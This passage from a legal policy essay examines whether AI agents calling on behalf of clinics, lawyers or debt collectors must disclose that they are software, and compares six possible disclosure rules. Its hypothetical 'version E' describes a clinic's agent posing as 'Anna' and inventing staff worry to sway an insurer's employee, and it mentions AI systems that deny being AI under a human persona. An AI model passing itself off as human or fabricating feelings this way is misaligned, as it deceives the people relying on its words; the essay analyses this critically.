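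### The UK's guidance

In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance for businesses that use AI agents with their customers. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for its AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

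The CMA tells businesses to disclose the AI if knowing about it "might affect people's decisions". This resembles the FTC's idea of materiality, but "might" is a lower threshold than the FTC's "likely to". A UK clinic would, under almost any reading, have to disclose an AI agent that comforts clients, but it might not need to disclose one that only reschedules appointments. The CMA also warns against overstating the role of AI in a service, which covers a business that presents its employees' work as a machine's.

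The CMA's guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, but it shows what the regulator expects. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), by the law firm Cripps, interprets the guidance and a CMA research paper on the same subject as signs that enforcement will increase. All of the CMA's examples concern customers, such as a shopper seeking a refund or someone comparing deals.

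### The insurer's employee in version E

In version E, the clinic's AI agent phones a patient's insurer to argue for twenty sessions of therapy. "Hi, it's Anna from the clinic," it says. The insurer's employee asks how the patient is doing. The agent replies, "She's been struggling. We're all quite worried about her." The employee marks the request as urgent.

The therapist's notes may well support what Anna told the employee about the patient, but nobody at the clinic had expressed any worry. The employee gave weight to what Anna said because it seemed to be a colleague's impression of the patient.

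The employee is neither a consumer of the clinic's services nor its patient, so most existing duties don't apply. The bot disclosure laws of Maine and Utah cover only consumer dealings. Informed consent and a lawyer's or therapist's duty to communicate are owed to the client. The TCPA mainly covers calls to homes and mobile phones, and an insurer that publishes a number for these requests has invited such calls anyway. The CMA's guidance covers only customers. Licensing law doesn't help, because Anna claims no licence and isn't treating anyone.

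Agency law doesn't cover this either. Its rules on undisclosed principals deal with agents who hide whom they represent, but Anna names the clinic in the first sentence. They don't address hiding that the caller is software, because they assume that every agent is a person. If Anna invented a suicide attempt, the insurer could use the law of fraud, misrepresentation or contract. If everything Anna said was accurate, the employee would probably have no legal complaint except under the EU's AI Act.

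### The argument for extending the duty

The case for protecting people like the insurer's employee has four premises:

1. People reasonably assume that whoever speaks for a professional is human.
2. Knowing otherwise would change what they reveal, rely on or agree to.
3. The principal knows and can tell them cheaply, while they can't easily find out for themselves.
4. Existing duties miss many of these exchanges.

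Even if all four are true, a duty to disclose requires a further principle, roughly that someone who benefits from another person's reasonable mistake should correct it if they can do so easily. American law does not generally accept this principle. Disney was allowed to keep quiet about a fact that would have changed every landowner's price, and the FTC doesn't treat a pure omission as deceptive.

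Supporters therefore have to explain why hiding the AI is worse than hiding the buyer. The best answer is that a deployer who gives an AI agent a human name and voice causes people to mistake it for a human, rather than just failing to correct them. Disney's buyers would have done something similar if they had posed as farmers looking for pasture. This answer is persuasive for Anna, who says "we're all quite worried", but much less so for an AI agent that sends a terse, unsigned email. A duty based on this argument would cover AI agents that converse in a human manner but not those that just send information.

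### Will people keep assuming that a human is speaking?

The assumption that a caller is human may not stay reasonable for long. Companies such as SuperDial already sell AI agents that phone insurers, and the employees who answer will soon notice. In a year or two, they may think any patient, tireless caller is software. If a legislature took two years to pass a disclosure law, the law could protect a belief that those employees no longer held.

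One reply is that doubting every caller also does harm. An employee who suspects that every caller is a machine may be curt with a real receptionist or ignore a therapist who is frightened for a patient. If people no longer knew what to expect, a disclosure rule would be useful because reliable notices would remove that doubt.

Expectations also change faster for some people than for others. An insurance employee may take eighty such calls a day, while a retired tenant may get one call in ten years from a law firm's AI agent about a lease. The listeners who knew least about AI were also the worst at recognising its voice. The objection is therefore strong for specialist phone lines and weak for the general public. Legislators could let a business agree in advance to receive undisclosed AI calls, which an insurer could do in its contracts with clinics. That would be more precise than an exception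 for "obvious" AI, because nobody would have to guess what the employee knew.

### If the principal is bound anyway, why does it matter?

The clinic is responsible for what Anna says, and the insurer can hold the clinic to any agreement she makes. Moffatt recovered money from Air Canada without the tribunal having to decide whether people should know when they are talking to a chatbot. On this view, the person called needs to know whom to hold responsible, but doesn't need to know that the caller is software. This is right for simple exchanges. An employee who reads out the status of a claim is no worse off if the caller is an AI agent.

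But liability mostly compensates people for false statements and broken promises, and people can lose out in a conversation that contains neither. Saunders and Carter describe a debt collector's AI that questions a consumer to find out how much they can and will pay, then presses for immediate payment. The AI might say nothing false, but the debtor might have told it much less if they had known that software was analysing every answer. The insurer's employee might tell a friendly colleague at the clinic that these requests usually succeed if the therapist mentions a risk of relapse, but would be less likely to tell a system that could use the tip in its next three hundred calls.

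People may also rely on a statement because a person made it. "She seemed worse on Tuesday" is evidence if the speaker saw her on Tuesday. The same statement from an AI agent is at best a summary of somebody's notes, and an employee who knew it came from an AI agent could ask to see them.

Knowing that they are dealing with an AI can also affect people's legal rights. Under a uniform act that nearly every US state has adopted, a person who makes an error while dealing with an electronic agent can sometimes undo it if the agent gave them no chance to correct it and they act promptly. Someone who types an extra zero in an email negotiation with "Anna Reed" can hardly invoke that rule without knowing that Anna is a program.

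A more troubling objection in version E is that disclosure could hurt the patient. If the insurer's employee hangs up on AI callers or moves them to the back of the queue, the patient waits longer for treatment. Insurers also use software to refuse care and don't always say so in the refusal letter. If only clinics had to disclose, insurers would know more about clinics' methods than clinics would know about theirs.

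The law should put the same duty on both sides and stop insurers from giving a request less consideration because an AI agent made it. An insurer may still want to verify what the agent says. Misleading the insurer's employee is a poor way to respond to the insurer's conduct, because the employee didn't decide how the insurer uses software, and the clinic's next request will depend on whether the employee still believes its callers.

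### How cheap is it to tell people?

If a clinic's AI agent makes 300 calls and gives a five-second notice on each, the notices add 25 minutes of machine time. The main drawback is that some people will be less forthcoming or will end the call. Luo and colleagues' phone bot sold far less when it identified itself, though only because customers had learned a true fact. Rasmusen's reasoning about avoidable losses also suggests that the principal should disclose. It already knows that its caller is software, whereas the other person would have to guess or ask, and some AI systems deny being AI when a deployer has given them a human character.

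People often ignore notices, especially ones they see all day, but a listener can't scroll past one spoken on a phone call. An employee who hears it eighty times a day will stop paying attention to it, but by then the employee will know that many callers are AI agents. Listeners need to notice it only when it changes what they believe. That is a reason to keep it to one sentence, without warnings about errors and data.

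A duty to announce AI could seriously harm some people with disabilities. Someone who cannot speak may type words for a synthetic voice to read aloud, and the person they call may hang up because the voice sounds automated. A compulsory notice would make that more likely, and might force the caller to explain a disability to a stranger. The FCC proposed exempting artificial-voice calls by people with speech or hearing disabilities, whatever technology they use, from the rules on consent and identification. Saunders and Carter asked the agency to exclude voices produced by assistive devices from the definition of "artificial voice". Their approach seems better because the rules wouldn't cover these calls, so callers wouldn't have to claim an exemption.

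A duty that covers only AI agents mostly avoids making people who speak through AI devices reveal an illness, because it applies only when the AI decides what to say. A woman with motor neurone disease who chooses between three sentences that her device suggests is still the speaker, so the duty does not apply. If she asks an AI agent to phone her insurer while she sleeps, the agent chooses the words, and it can say that it is an AI system calling for her without mentioning her illness.

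### Do existing duties leave a gap that matters?

A large insurer can protect itself by contractually requiring clinics to identify AI callers or by refusing AI calls. Many lawyers would say that statutes should not protect companies with legal departments from a problem they can solve with a contract clause. If insurers were the only ones affected, there would be little need for a new law.

AI agents also contact people who have no contract with the principal and no lawyer. A clinic's agent may contact a landlord about renting a room, and a law firm's agent may call a witness about a car accident. Small businesses are often as exposed as consumers. Saunders and Carter cite an analysis by the insurer Nationwide, which found that scams using generative AI had targeted about a quarter of small business owners in the previous year. Scammers would ignore a disclosure rule, but if honest businesses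 followed it, an AI voice that didn't identify itself would be a warning sign.

Insurers will probably answer many of these calls with AI. When both sides use AI agents, no human holds a false belief for the notice to correct. The uniform act already recognises contracts that two electronic agents make without any human knowing the terms. A duty to disclose should therefore apply only when a human is at the other end.

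That condition is hard to apply because a supervisor may take over from the insurer's AI halfway through a call, and someone who later reads the transcript may assume that two employees were talking. The insurer's system might also send human callers to staff and AI callers to a queue for software, in which case the insurer would be worse off if Anna passed for human. The agents therefore need a way to identify themselves to each other, and Anna should repeat the spoken notice when a person joins the call.

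### Six possible rules

Legislators could adopt one or more of these rules. The duties would fall on different parties, and the rules would work differently in version E.

| Rule | Who bears the duty | What happens in version E | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always disclose | Deployer, using a notice the developer builds in | Anna begins by saying that she is an AI system calling for the clinic | Also covers messages where nobody cares |
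| Disclose when asked | Deployer; developer must make truthful answers possible | The employee finds out by asking | No help to someone who suspects nothing |
| Disclose only in regulated occupations | Licensed professional | Applies only if the duty covers people other than clients | Omits debt collectors, landlords and shops |
| Name a responsible licensed human | Licensed professional, with the deployer | The employee learns which therapist stands behind the request | The name can become a formality |
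| Machine-readable identifier | Developer and the phone or messaging company | The employee's screen marks the caller as AI | Useless if the equipment can't display it |
| Right to reach a person | Deployer | The clinic must put a staff member on the line | People must know they are talking to AI |

A rule that every AI agent must always disclose that it is an AI is the easiest to enforce, because a regulator can check compliance from a recording of the call. But it would cover too much unless it exempted simple reminders, as Saunders and Carter suggest. The duty should fall mainly on the deployer, which decides whom the agent contacts and what name it uses. A developer could supply the notice by default and prevent deployers from switching it off, as the EU's approach encourages. However, the developer can't know whether the person answering is a patient, an employee or another machine.

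Disclosure on request would work better in version E than it does for clients. An insurer could tell its employees to start every call by asking, "Am I speaking to a person?" Truthful answers would give them the same information as a compulsory notice. But a tenant who gets one call in ten years wouldn't think to ask. Disclosure on request therefore suits businesses that deal with AI agents all the time, and is a sensible minimum for everyone else.

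A rule limited to regulated occupations follows from the idea that people place special trust in professionals. But a licensed therapist's duties are mostly owed to clients, so to cover version E the legislature would have to extend this one to everyone the therapist deals with professionally. The rules for lawyers show that this is possible. Under the ABA's model rules, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person while representing a client. If a lawyer knows that the firm's AI agent tells the other side it is a junior associate, the lawyer already has a problem under these rules. But AI agents can also mislead people when no profession is involved, and the debt collector's AI may do more harm than Anna.

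Naming a responsible licensed human would give the other party someone to pursue if the deal goes wrong, as the law of undisclosed principals used to do. It would add little work in version E, because a request for treatment normally already identifies the clinician. It would help most in a "peer-to-peer" review, in which an insurer's doctor discusses a refusal with the patient's own clinician. The insurer expects a licensed colleague on that call, so an AI agent that took the clinician's place would come close to holding itself out as licensed. As with human review of AI drafts, the human may have little real involvement. A therapist whose name appears on 300 calls a day may know nothing about most of them, so the rule needs some evidence that the named person approved the request. The rule would also have to require disclosure that Anna is software, because naming the therapist doesn't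 tell the employee that.

A machine-readable identifier would be a signal attached to the call or message that other software can detect. *Look Who's Calling* (Hutnik and Wainwright, 2025) describes an FCC proposal of October 2025 for new caller ID requirements that would make information about callers more reliable. If phone companies could also transmit an identifier for AI callers, the employee would see it before answering, and the insurer's AI agent could read it too. Developers and phone companies would have to agree on a standard, which could take years, and the identifier wouldn't help a person whose old desk phone can't display it. Requiring an identifier is the best rule for exchanges between two AI agents, but it is a poor substitute for spoken disclosure when a person is listening.

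A right to reach a person would address the consequences of using AI as well as people's ignorance that it is being used. The FCC has proposed something similar for telephone, cable and internet companies that use foreign call centres. Its *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026) would require companies to say at the start of each call that someone outside the United States is handling it, and to transfer the customer to a US representative on request. Transferred customers could not wait longer than those whose calls went straight to a US centre. The agency also asked whether a transfer is complete when the phone rings or only when somebody answers.

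The proposal concerns workers' location rather than AI, but it sensibly pairs a duty to disclose with a duty to transfer the call on request. Customers can't ask for a transfer if they don't know that they have reached a foreign call centre, just as people won't ask for a human if they don't know that Anna is software. In version E, the clinic would need a staff member who could come to the phone during the insurer's hours or call back the same day. A clinic that bought the AI agent because it had nobody to make calls would find this burdensome, though one person could probably handle the few transfers that insurers requested. The patient also benefits, because an insurer's employee who has doubts can speak to someone who knows the case instead of refusing the request.

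Under the most useful rules for version E, the AI agent would open the call by saying, "I'm an AI system calling for the counselling clinic about a patient's treatment. Her therapist, Dr Okafor, approved this request, and I can connect you with our staff." The clinic should have the duty to make the agent say this, and Dr Okafor should be responsible for the truth of the part about approval. The developer would have to supply a system that doesn't contradict the statement later in the call, whatever name the clinic gives the system.
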